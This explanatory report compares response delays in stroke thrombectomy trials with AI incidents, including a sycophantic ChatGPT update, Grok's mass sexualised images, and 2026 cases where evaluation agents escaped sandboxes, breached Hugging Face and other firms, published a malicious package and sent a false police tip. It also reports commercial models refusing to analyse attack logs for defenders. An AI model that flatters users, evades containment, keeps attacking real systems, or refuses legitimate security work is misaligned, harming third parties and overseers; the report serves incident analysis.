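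One trial, LASTE, also enrolled people with scores of 0 to 2, meaning that nearly every region looked damaged. In the trial as a whole, 13.3% of patients became independent with thrombectomy and 7.5% without it. Thrombectomy may not help if the damage is too severe. In an exploratory analysis of another trial, SELECT2, patients with at least 26 millilitres of brain that looked very dark on CT, a sign of severe damage, did not benefit from thrombectomy and had more complications such as brain swelling.

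These results also show that scans measure the core imperfectly. If thrombectomy helps people whose scans show almost nothing but core, some of the tissue that doctors classified as dead was probably still alive. Prabhakaran and colleagues now call such areas "predicted core". Strict limits on core size spare some patients a useless procedure but exclude others who would have benefited.

### Why the late trials found such large effects

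In trials, patients treated after six hours gained more from thrombectomy than patients treated earlier, even though a longer delay should kill more brain tissue and reduce the benefit. Albers (2021) calls this the "late window paradox". In the pooled early trials, 46% of patients had a good outcome with thrombectomy and 27% without it. In the late trials, DAWN and DEFUSE 3, the combined figures were 47% and 15%.

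The treated patients did about equally well in both periods, so the larger effect came from the control groups, which did worse in the late trials. Part of the reason is alteplase, a drug that reopens some blocked arteries without thrombectomy. Nogueira and Jovin note that 88% of the control patients in the early trials received it, compared with about 14% in DAWN, where most had arrived too late to get it. The DAWN control group also included more people who were over 80 or had severe strokes.

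Treated patients did just as well after 12 hours as others did after four, probably because the late trials accepted only people whose tissue was dying slowly. According to *Time is brain*, the core of a typical large-vessel stroke reaches 54 millilitres in about ten hours. In DAWN, the median core was still under 9 millilitres more than 12 hours after the patient was last known well.

Neurologists call patients fast or slow progressors, depending on how quickly the core grows. That speed depends largely on collateral circulation. Suppose one patient's core grows by 20 millilitres an hour and another's by 2. After three and a half hours, the fast progressor's core has reached 70 millilitres, the limit for DEFUSE 3. The slow progressor's core is only 24 millilitres after 12 hours. If both reach hospital at 12 hours, only the slow progressor can enter the trial, so the results will make a 12-hour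 delay look almost harmless.

Slow progressors still need treatment. In slides for stroke specialists in Ontario, Periera (2018) explains that collaterals eventually fail and that, if blood flow does not return, the damage usually reaches its full size in about three days. In the DEFUSE 3 control group, the median core was about 10 millilitres at the start, and the damaged area grew by a median of 33 millilitres over the next day. That growth helps explain why so few of these patients recovered without thrombectomy.

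### Speed still matters

The late trials measured the benefit only for patients who still qualified for treatment, and most late arrivals do not. Nogueira and Jovin estimate that about a third of patients who arrive 6 to 24 hours after a large-vessel stroke would meet DAWN's imaging criteria. If a third of 100 late arrivals have thrombectomy, and 36 in every 100 treated become independent because of it, about 12 more patients become independent. In the pooled early trials, thrombectomy three hours after onset led to 24 more independent patients per 100. The comparison is rough because the early trials also excluded some patients, but it suggests that waiting could halve the total benefit even though the effect among treated patients looks larger.

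Delay mainly harms fast progressors. MDedge's *Thrombectomy's success treating strokes prompts rethinking of selection criteria* (2018) reports Jovin's estimate that a third to a half of patients are slow progressors, and that most patients in the first six hours are fast progressors. Fast progressors do not benefit from later thrombectomy. Endovascular Today describes a similar pattern in patients transferred between hospitals for the procedure. In the early window, 52% of transferred patients did well, compared with 60% of those who went straight to a thrombectomy centre. In DAWN, transferred patients did no worse.

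Delay may reduce the benefit of treatment even for slow progressors. *Magnitude of Benefit of Endovascular Thrombectomy 6-24 Hours After Onset* (Saver, 2018) calculated that thrombectomy in DAWN benefited 56 of every 100 patients who entered the trial at 6 to 12 hours and 45 of every 100 who entered at 12 to 24 hours. The trial was too small to show that this difference was real. *Do Physicians Intuitively Select Slow Progressors for Thrombectomy* (2025) found no relationship between hospital delays and outcomes in late-window patients, and suggested that doctors may have mostly chosen people who could tolerate a delay.

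DAWN and DEFUSE 3 did not keep detailed records of the people they turned away, so the full harm caused by delay in the late window is unknown. An ambulance crew cannot tell a slow progressor from a fast one, because only a scan shows the core. The safest policy is therefore to treat every patient as if their tissue were dying quickly.

### What the 2026 guideline recommends

In the American Heart Association guideline by Prabhakaran and colleagues, class 1 recommendations are strong, class 2a moderate and class 2b weak. The table lists the main recommendations for adults. Those for thrombectomy apply to patients who had little or no disability before the stroke. Except in the last row, they cover only blockages of the internal carotid artery or the first segment of the middle cerebral artery.

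| Treatment | Time | Imaging and other conditions | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombolysis | Up to 4.5 hours from onset or last known well | CT or MRI to rule out bleeding; disabling symptoms | 1 |
| Thrombolysis | Unknown onset, up to 4.5 hours after someone notices symptoms | Small enough damage on DWI, with no marked change on FLAIR | 2a |
| Thrombolysis | 4.5 to 9 hours from last known well, or up to 9 hours from the midpoint of sleep | Penumbra on a perfusion scan | 2a |
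| Thrombolysis | 4.5 to 24 hours | Large-vessel blockage with penumbra; thrombectomy not available | 2b |
| Thrombectomy | Up to 6 hours | ASPECTS 3 to 10 | 1 |
| Thrombectomy | Up to 6 hours | ASPECTS 0 to 2; under 80; no significant swelling | 2a |
| Thrombectomy | 6 to 24 hours | ASPECTS 6 to 10 | 1 |
| Thrombectomy | 6 to 24 hours | ASPECTS 3 to 5; under 80; no significant swelling | 1 |
| Thrombectomy | Up to 24 hours | Blocked basilar artery, which feeds the brainstem; severe symptoms; limited damage | 1 |

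The guideline covers research published up to March 2025. *Acute Ischemic Stroke in 2026*, a later review, still presents DAWN and DEFUSE 3 as the pivotal trials for late thrombectomy.

Perfusion scans helped to extend the thrombectomy window to 24 hours, but the guideline no longer requires them for thrombectomy. It describes them as useful if they are immediately available (class 2a). One reason is that thrombectomy worked about as well in the AURORA trials that had not required perfusion scans as in those that had. Doctors still need some measure of the damage, but an ASPECTS score from an ordinary CT scan is often enough. The guideline does require advanced imaging for late thrombolysis. Tenecteplase showed no clear benefit in TWIST, a trial that used only ordinary CT to select wake-up patients, though the trial was probably too small to show whether the drug helps them.

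Under the guideline, doctors should not delay thrombolysis for advanced scans within the first 4.5 hours. Most patients still have tissue to save then, so a scan would seldom change the decision, and fast progressors would lose tissue while they waited. Later, elapsed time is a poor proxy for how much tissue doctors can still save. Two people last known well 12 hours ago may have cores of 5 and 100 millilitres, and a scan can show the difference. A direct measurement is better than elapsed time wherever one exists and is quick enough to use.

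## How fast did harm spread when chatbots and image tools went wrong?

Stroke researchers can compare thousands of patients whose treatment began at known times. The evidence on AI incidents is much thinner, but a few cases are documented well enough to date most stages of the response. OpenAI reversed a faulty ChatGPT update within five days of starting to release it. Elon Musk's company xAI took about three weeks to restrict an image tool that people were using to undress strangers in photos. Harm from months of conversation with a chatbot has emerged even more slowly, and is harder to date because people disagree about how much of it the chatbot causes.

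### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the date of each step in the company's response.

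The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff monitoring use of the new version had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Containment came on Tuesday 29 April, five days after onset.

The fault came from how OpenAI trains its models. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

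The fault was also harder to notice because users liked agreeable answers. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of people using the old version. Other tests also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

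The testers gave OpenAI a first signal, but nobody had yet recognised the problem as sycophancy. Most of the delay after release was in detection. OpenAI took three days to notice the problem, less than a day to soften it and about two days to remove it. But holding the update back for more testing could have prevented the incident.

In a blog post named after OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Willison (2025) compares the company's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release and to let testers' doubts block the release even when the numbers look fine.

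OpenAI did not publish how many conversations the update affected, so nobody outside the company can chart how the harm grew. It probably accumulated at a fairly steady rate once everyone had the new version, because a flattering answer to one user does not make a flattering answer to another more likely. If so, most of the exposure had happened by Sunday night. The prompt change could reduce the harm only during the last day or two, while the rollback was under way.

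### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. Anyone on X could tag the @Grok account under another person's photograph and ask for changes, and the account would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began using Grok to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses.

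The most detailed chronology is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the result of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. It relies partly on what the companies told the investigators. With one event added from press coverage, the main dates are:

- **March to April 2025:** xAI lets the @Grok account generate images and, about a month later, edit them.
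- **23 to 24 December:** xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's.
- **28 December:** X and xAI learn that people are using Grok to make sexual images without consent. X starts its crisis protocol, and the @Grok account posts an apology for an image of two young girls.
- **31 December:** Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand for image edits surges.
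- **8 January 2026:** xAI limits image generation through @Grok to paying users and blocks the account from producing sexualised images of identifiable people.
- **14 January:** xAI extends the block to its other versions of Grok.

The onset is harder to date than this list suggests. People had been using Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. The new button came just before the surge, but it sent users to Grok's website. Most of the images that caused concern came from the @Grok account, which had already been able to edit pictures for eight months. Publicity may have mattered as much as the new feature. About 24 December is a reasonable start date for the surge, but not for the first harm. Press accounts often begin on 29 December because the best-known estimate of the number of images starts on that date.

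### How many images were there?

That estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, an image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

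The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results from a sample of Grok's images, of which 12,995, or 65%, were sexualised. Applying that share to all the images Grok made in 11 days gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, or about 190 a minute. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which scales up to an estimated 23,338 over the same period.

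With a sample this large, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and its plausible range from chance alone is about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors by the AI tool could matter more than chance. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* also notes that the CCDH did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs. Some pictures may have shown invented people, people who had consented, or people who were already wearing swimwear, so the three million figure is not a count of victims or of images made without consent.

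In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) describe a separate estimate by The New York Times. Data from an analytics company showed that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find images containing women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

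The two estimates differ by about 1.2 million, mostly because the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the CCDH also counted men and children. The CCDH's two extra days explain little of the gap, since they added only about 200,000 images of any kind. For women alone, the CCDH's figure was just under two million, close to the Times's. The scale is therefore probably right, although both groups relied on automated classification and could have made similar mistakes.

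A third count, by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, was lower. She analysed the @Grok account's output over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is around 160,000 a day, compared with an average of 273,000 in the CCDH's estimate. A narrower definition could explain the gap.

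### How quickly the images multiplied

In the nine days before Musk's post, Grok produced 311,762 images, or about 35,000 a day. Over the next nine days it averaged about 490,000 a day, 14 times the earlier rate. Output peaked at nearly 600,000 images a day, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson in *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a syndicated version of the same article.

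Because the average was so close to the peak, the volume must have stayed high for most of the period. Harm spread from person to person at first, as people saw the public results and made their own. It then accumulated at a high, fairly steady rate. If 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, as the Times estimated, each further day of delay added about 200,000 of them.

X and xAI became aware of the problem on 28 December, before almost all of these images were produced. The CCDH's total for 11 days is only slightly larger than the Times's total for the last nine, so more than nine in ten of the images date from 31 December or later. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate counts, but even a large error would not change the conclusion. Switching off image editing on the @Grok account between 28 and 31 December could have prevented most of the public images.

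### Why the response took so long

X and xAI took some steps at once. They told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they searched for offending posts from 28 December, removed them and suspended some accounts. But removing pictures one at a time does little when the tool is producing thousands more every hour. They did not limit what Grok would generate until 11 days later. The Commissioner called this response "insufficient and untimely".

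Early evidence suggests that Grok's safeguards failed to block even plain requests. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, collected requests and images from 25 December to 1 January and found that "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were among the common words in the requests. On 6 January, Fortune (2026) reported that Grok would still respond to a plain request to put a woman in a transparent bikini. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got around their safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". If that were the main cause, some delay would be understandable, because engineers would have had to identify and block each trick.

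Limiting the tool to paying users also required no new way of recognising sexual images, so xAI could presumably have done it, or suspended the feature, much earlier. Engineering difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole delay, though public sources do not show what staff discussed during those 11 days.

Musk first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's use, according to Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries. Their central allegation is that executives chose weak safeguards to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The company rejects this, and a spokesperson said it had "acted promptly" when people found ways to misuse the tool, in a statement quoted by Silverman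 (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

Understaffing could also have slowed the response. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle with an incident on this scale, even with management's full support.

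### When did xAI contain the problem?

Sources disagree about what xAI blocked and when. Most news reports describe a limit to paying users on 8 or 9 January, followed by a block on undressing real people on 14 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company's announcement of the later measure, which applied to everyone on X. But the companies told the Canadian investigators that they had already blocked such requests to the @Grok account on 8 January and extended the block to the website and app on 14 January.

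Outside tests support the claim of improvement on X. In Bouchaud's early sample, 53% of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 to 14 January the share had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The tests do not support the claim about the website and app, because AI Forensics and the Times both found that these still produced sexual images after the block. AI Forensics described some of those images as far more explicit than the ones on X.

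The harm was therefore only partly contained on 14 January, and images that Grok had already posted stayed online after the block. In March, X told the Canadian investigators that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the total. In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada still considered the matter unresolved and recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked, but they declined. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

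### Delusions and suicidal thinking over weeks of use

Some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over weeks or months. Families and former users have alleged in court that such conversations reinforced delusions or worsened suicidal thinking. Each answer may look harmless, or merely too agreeable, so the problem becomes visible only over many conversations.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually came to confide in it, and that it encouraged his suicidal thinking. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, that the rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November,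 arguing that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California on 6 November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and three concerned delusions and related psychological harm. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle similar claims by other families. These settlements do not establish whether a chatbot caused the harm.

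If the Raines' account of the flagged messages is accurate, there were about four months in which someone could have responded to a worsening pattern. The automated flags were a first signal but did not by themselves count as detection.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common these conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are difficult to measure.

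The company had recognised the general risk months before. In its account of the sycophantic update on 2 May, OpenAI mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. It had research under way on emotional reliance, but had not yet made this part of its checks before a release. Its main changes came later:

- On 4 August 2025, ChatGPT began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.
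- On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.
- On 29 September, it introduced parental controls.
- On 3 October, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's answers met its standards, compared with 77% before.

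The test scores do not show whether fewer people came to harm. The April rollback had not solved the problem either. Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so undoing that update could not fix whatever went wrong in his case. A last known good version may still have faults other than the one that prompted the rollback. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

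### Do chatbots cause these crises?

The evidence that chatbots cause mental health crises is still weak. OpenAI's figures show how many people have worrying conversations, but not how many would have been in crisis anyway. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would receive many such messages even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. People may also use a chatbot more because they are getting worse, in which case heavy use would accompany a crisis without causing it.

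In individual cases, a transcript can show a chatbot agreeing with a false belief and the user becoming more certain of it. This makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, especially if the person had no earlier symptoms. But the transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, and the cases that reach court or the press are not typical of users in general.

An experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause. Everyone had a chatbot, so the experiment lacked an untreated group like those that made the alteplase trials informative. It also did not test whether chatbots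 cause delusions or suicidal thinking.

It is reasonable to conclude that chatbots can leave some vulnerable people worse off, but not to put a number on how many. A developer does not need that number to act on an individual warning, but would need it to estimate how much harm each week of delay causes, so nobody can make that estimate yet.

### Detection and decision

In the GPT-4o case, most of the delay was in detecting the problem. OpenAI acted within a day of recognising it, and the rollback took most of the remaining time. With Grok, the delay was mainly in deciding to act, since the companies knew by 28 December but did not restrict the tool until 8 January. Both kinds of delay occurred with prolonged chatbot use. Warning signs in individual conversations apparently did not reach anyone who could act on them, and OpenAI took months to choose, build and release its changes after it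 had recognised the general risk.

In the table, detection starts on the date each company says it acknowledged the problem. Staff may have known earlier, in which case the company took longer to decide than the table shows.

| | GPT-4o update | Grok images | Prolonged chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 24 April 2025 | About 24 December 2025 for the surge | Unknown |
| First signal | Testers' doubts before release | Reports from May 2025 | Flagged messages by December 2024, as the Raines allege |
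| Detection | 27 April | 28 December | 2 May 2025 at the latest |
| First mitigation | Late on 27 April | 8 January 2026 | 4 August 2025 |
| Containment | 29 April | 14 January, partial | Not demonstrated |
| Onset to detection | 3 days | About 4 days | Unknown |
| Detection to first mitigation | Less than a day | 11 days | About 3 months |
| Detection to containment | 2 days | 17 days, partial | Unknown |
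| Main source of delay | Detection | Decision | Both |

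## How fast did harm spread when AI agents acted on real systems?

A chatbot or image tool usually does harm one request at a time, but an agent can take thousands of steps on a single instruction, so it may finish doing damage before anyone reads its logs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Both companies had believed the tests could not reach the open internet. Their published accounts give times for the harm and the response, some to the minute.

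### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It runs the test without the safeguards in its public products, because those would hide what the model can do. In July 2026, agents looking for ways to pass the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In an August technical report, OpenAI traced the problem back to the spring.

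By 26 May, agents in OpenAI's research environment had reached the internet when they should not have and were leaving messages for one another on an internal software service. An internal team noticed both around that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the messages or see why they mattered.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Responders had identified the test and much of the relevant behaviour, so this was a failure of judgement more than of monitoring. The activity may have looked normal because people expect attacks in a hacking test.

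The third warning was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overwhelmed the software service they had held administrator control of since 26 June. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, took the service offline the same day and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. They blocked the route the agents had used to reach the internet and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again by a different route at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

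The repair had held for less than two days, including at most about one day of testing. Responders had dealt with a broken service and a security flaw, both familiar problems, but they also faced an unfamiliar one, because the agents kept looking for a way out after one route was blocked. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. It also accepts that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

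The delay may also have changed the agents' behaviour. The model most responsible for the intrusion had trained during the weeks when agents could message one another and reach the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods, which can reinforce the use of those methods. If that happened here, later agents gained practice at getting around restrictions in the weeks after May, as well as time to do it.

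### How the intrusion grew

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. More than 50 agents joined it within a few hours, and by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI later let these three outside researchers study the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

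This growth happened partly because each agent could use what the others had found, and partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July as part of its testing.

OpenAI's report gives these times for the main steps, all in UTC:

- **10 July, 09:41:** Agents obtain 14 working Hugging Face user credentials and share them on the message board.
- **11 July, 04:38:** Agents read confidential settings from a Hugging Face server. Within half an hour, some of the company's own credentials are on the board.
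- **11 July, 16:07:** Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time.
- **Early on 12 July:** Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers, less than 13 hours after that first command.
- **13 July, 00:50:** Agents download private source code.

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, in one part of the breach, the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from a first foothold to full control of a server.

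Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, covers 17,613 actions. The Italian technology firm noze breaks them down by day in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for targets |
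| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between its servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

The harm rose in steps, each time the agents gained a new kind of access. If Hugging Face had shut them out at noon on 11 July, they would have had some of its credentials but would not have run a command on its servers. By the next morning they had administrator access. The agents took 44% of their actions on the day they got in, but the number of actions is a poor measure of harm because most of their actions overall failed.

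The final damage was limited. Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an employee who noticed that the agents had issued every destructive cloud command as a simulation. Another agent with the same access could have destroyed systems and done irreversible damage over the same weekend.

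The attack was also slowing before Hugging Face stopped it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The response on 13 July therefore can't explain the whole decline.

### How the two companies found out

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The last action that investigators recovered came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access and about 58 hours after the agents first read data from a Hugging Face server.

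Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates both detection and response to "earlier this week" but gives no hour. Staff therefore probably recognised the attack on Monday and contained it the same day. Most of the 58 hours passed before anyone understood what was happening.

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced alerts over the weekend, but none received a high enough severity rating, and nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face says an AI system that sorts security alerts eventually did. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

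Working out what the agents had done caused another delay. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, which refused because the material looked like an attack. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says this would normally take days, but it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

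OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI had the agents' records, and Hugging Face had evidence from the attack, including the name of an OpenAI server. It is unclear when Hugging Face found that name, but the companies did not compare this evidence until 20 July.

The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. It was about agents in another ExploitGym run, which were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Three minutes before the shutdown began, they also solved the exercise OpenAI had set them.

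On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. It also confirmed that the OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used both appeared in its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI took longer to contain its agents than Hugging Face took to protect itself from them. Hugging Face had protected itself by 13 July, but OpenAI did not stop the evaluation until 19 July. At that point, a different model was regaining administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, and it stopped training the model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too. A victim can protect itself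 by cutting off the attacker, but the developer has to find every copy of the system that might do the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI says its agents had also got into accounts on other companies' services.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. It sent notices on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

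The decision to stop took less than a day, but the earliest incidents had gone unrecognised for roughly three months, since April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the activity.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unrecognised for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its cyber tests, and found no other cases as serious. The first search had relied on an AI agent, partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly. That fast review was enough to justify stopping the tests, but not to establish how many organisations were affected.

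All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and anyone who wanted to limit the harm had to notice it in that time. By July, a quick response could only prevent new incidents and help the affected organisations repair the damage.

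### One hour online

The fastest harm came when Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, or about one every four minutes.

One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely checks new packages for harmful code. Claude obtained credentials from that system and used them to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package stopped new downloads but did not undo the access Claude had already gained. Anthropic would have been too late to prevent that access even if it had reviewed every transcript the next morning.

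PyPI responded quickly because its system only had to identify a harmful package. Nobody there needed to know that an AI agent had written it, or why. Anthropic had the agent's reasoning on record but did not identify the incident until its review in July.

### Warnings in the transcripts

Some of the clearest signals were in text that Claude itself had written. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, and each time it carried on even after it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the target was real. A person reading that reasoning as it was written could have stopped the run at that point. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and did so after the runs had finished, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

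In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. If someone is alerted when a model tries to abandon a test, the attempt could be a useful warning.

An internal research model stopped its attack by itself once it concluded that its target was real. This was quicker than any human response, but Anthropic doubts that this behavior was reliable. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

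The Mythos 5 transcript shows why reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After more tests, Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also tested a new automated monitor on the old transcripts. The monitor caught the other incidents but missed this one because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

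A developer can have the right transcript and still misjudge what happened. The agent's actions are probably a safer guide to whether to stop a run than its beliefs. A new connection to an outside system is a reason to intervene whether or not the agent believes the system is real.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions that Claude had taken on real websites. Fortune and The Business Times reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

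The harmful act was a single message, so there was nothing left to contain once Claude had sent it. The developer could still limit the consequences by telling the police that the tip was false. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did little harm. If detectives had taken it seriously, each day without a correction could have wasted their time or drawn an innocent person into an investigation. In such cases, notifying the people affected quickly matters more than stopping the system quickly.

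Anthropic judged the overall impact of the actions on real websites to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already tightened its cyber tests over the summer.

### Two earlier interventions

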